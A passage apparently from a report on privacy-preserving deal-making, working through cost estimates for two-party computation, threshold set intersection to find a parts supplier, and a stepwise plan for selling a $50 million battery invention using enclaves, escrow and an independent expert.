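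A two-party program can be worth building for a company whose agents trade all day. If it costs $50,000 to build and audit, and having a person handle each sale costs $100, it pays for itself after 500 sales. The program should use malicious security and the fair two-round exchange described earlier.

### The search for a parts supplier

The manufacturer has 20 candidate suppliers and wants one that stocks at least 40 of the 50 parts for an unannounced product. If it sent the parts list to all of them, they and probably some competitors would learn what it is building.

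If the parts have standard numbers, the manufacturer should first search suppliers' published catalogues. For the rest, it should use threshold PSI that tells only its own agent whether the number of matches reaches 40. Each supplier should use a stock list it registered in advance and allow the manufacturer only one run, with a padded list of fixed size. A supplier that falls short then learns almost nothing about the product. If three suppliers pass, the manufacturer can send them the list under a non-disclosure agreement and ask for prices and proofs of their emissions. The list may stay sensitive until the product launches, perhaps 18 months later, so the PSI software should not depend on 256-bit curves.

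If the parts lack standard numbers, exact matching will miss too many of them. A purchasing consultant who knows which seals fit which pumps would probably do better than any protocol here, as long as the consultant doesn't also work for a competitor. A language model in an enclave is the alternative when there is no such consultant or the manufacturer has to repeat the search every week.

### An invention worth $50 million

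Suppose the battery is worth $50 million with the investor's backing and $20 million without it. The NDAI model then predicts a price of $35 million. The battery's $50 million value exceeds the model's limit of about $38 million for a secret that one host can steal alone, so it is too valuable to entrust to the hardware. But that limit assumes a 0.5 percent chance of detection, and a 0.66 percent chance would raise it to $50 million.

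An employee of the host is a more plausible thief than the company itself. Suppose someone with the right access would lose $2 million in earnings and penalties if caught, and has a 90 percent chance of being caught. The same formula gives a limit of

$2 million × 0.9/0.1 = $18 million

An investor who would otherwise pay $35 million could offer more than that and still come out ahead. Most investors would never consider it, but the inventor can't tell which ones would.

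The inventor should therefore not put the whole recipe into an enclave on the strength of the hardware alone, particularly before servers have the complete fix for Mior and while the state of elliptic curves is unclear. A safer sequence would be:

1. Apply for a patent on the parts that the inventor is willing to publish.
2. Use two-party computation to check that the investor's budget covers the inventor's minimum.
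3. Let a neutral model examine the test results, without the recipe, and answer yes or no. It should run in an enclave at a cloud company with no stake in the deal, on a randomly chosen machine from an approved list, over a post-quantum connection.
4. Sign a contract that sets the price, forbids other uses of the recipe and puts the money in escrow.
5. Have an independent expert, whom both sides accept, read the recipe and repeat the most important test in a laboratory.
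6. Release the recipe and the money together.

If the expert and the lawyers cost $150,000, that is about 0.4 percent of the price. The expert can also build a cell and test it, which a model in an enclave can't do. The enclave is most useful in the third step, where the inventor may want to approach ten investors and can't afford ten experts.

The main reason to send the recipe into an enclave anyway would be a shortage of independent experts. In a narrow field, everyone qualified to judge the battery may work for a competitor, and an expert can't forget the recipe if the deal fails. The inventor should still sign the contract first. If the invention can be divided, the inventor can also hold part of it back. Showing the investor's agent $38 million worth of the invention would bring in $26.6 million, and the inventor could make another $4.8 million from the rest. The total of $31.4 million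 is $3.6 million less than a full sale would bring, which is a reasonable price for keeping the most valuable step out of the enclave.
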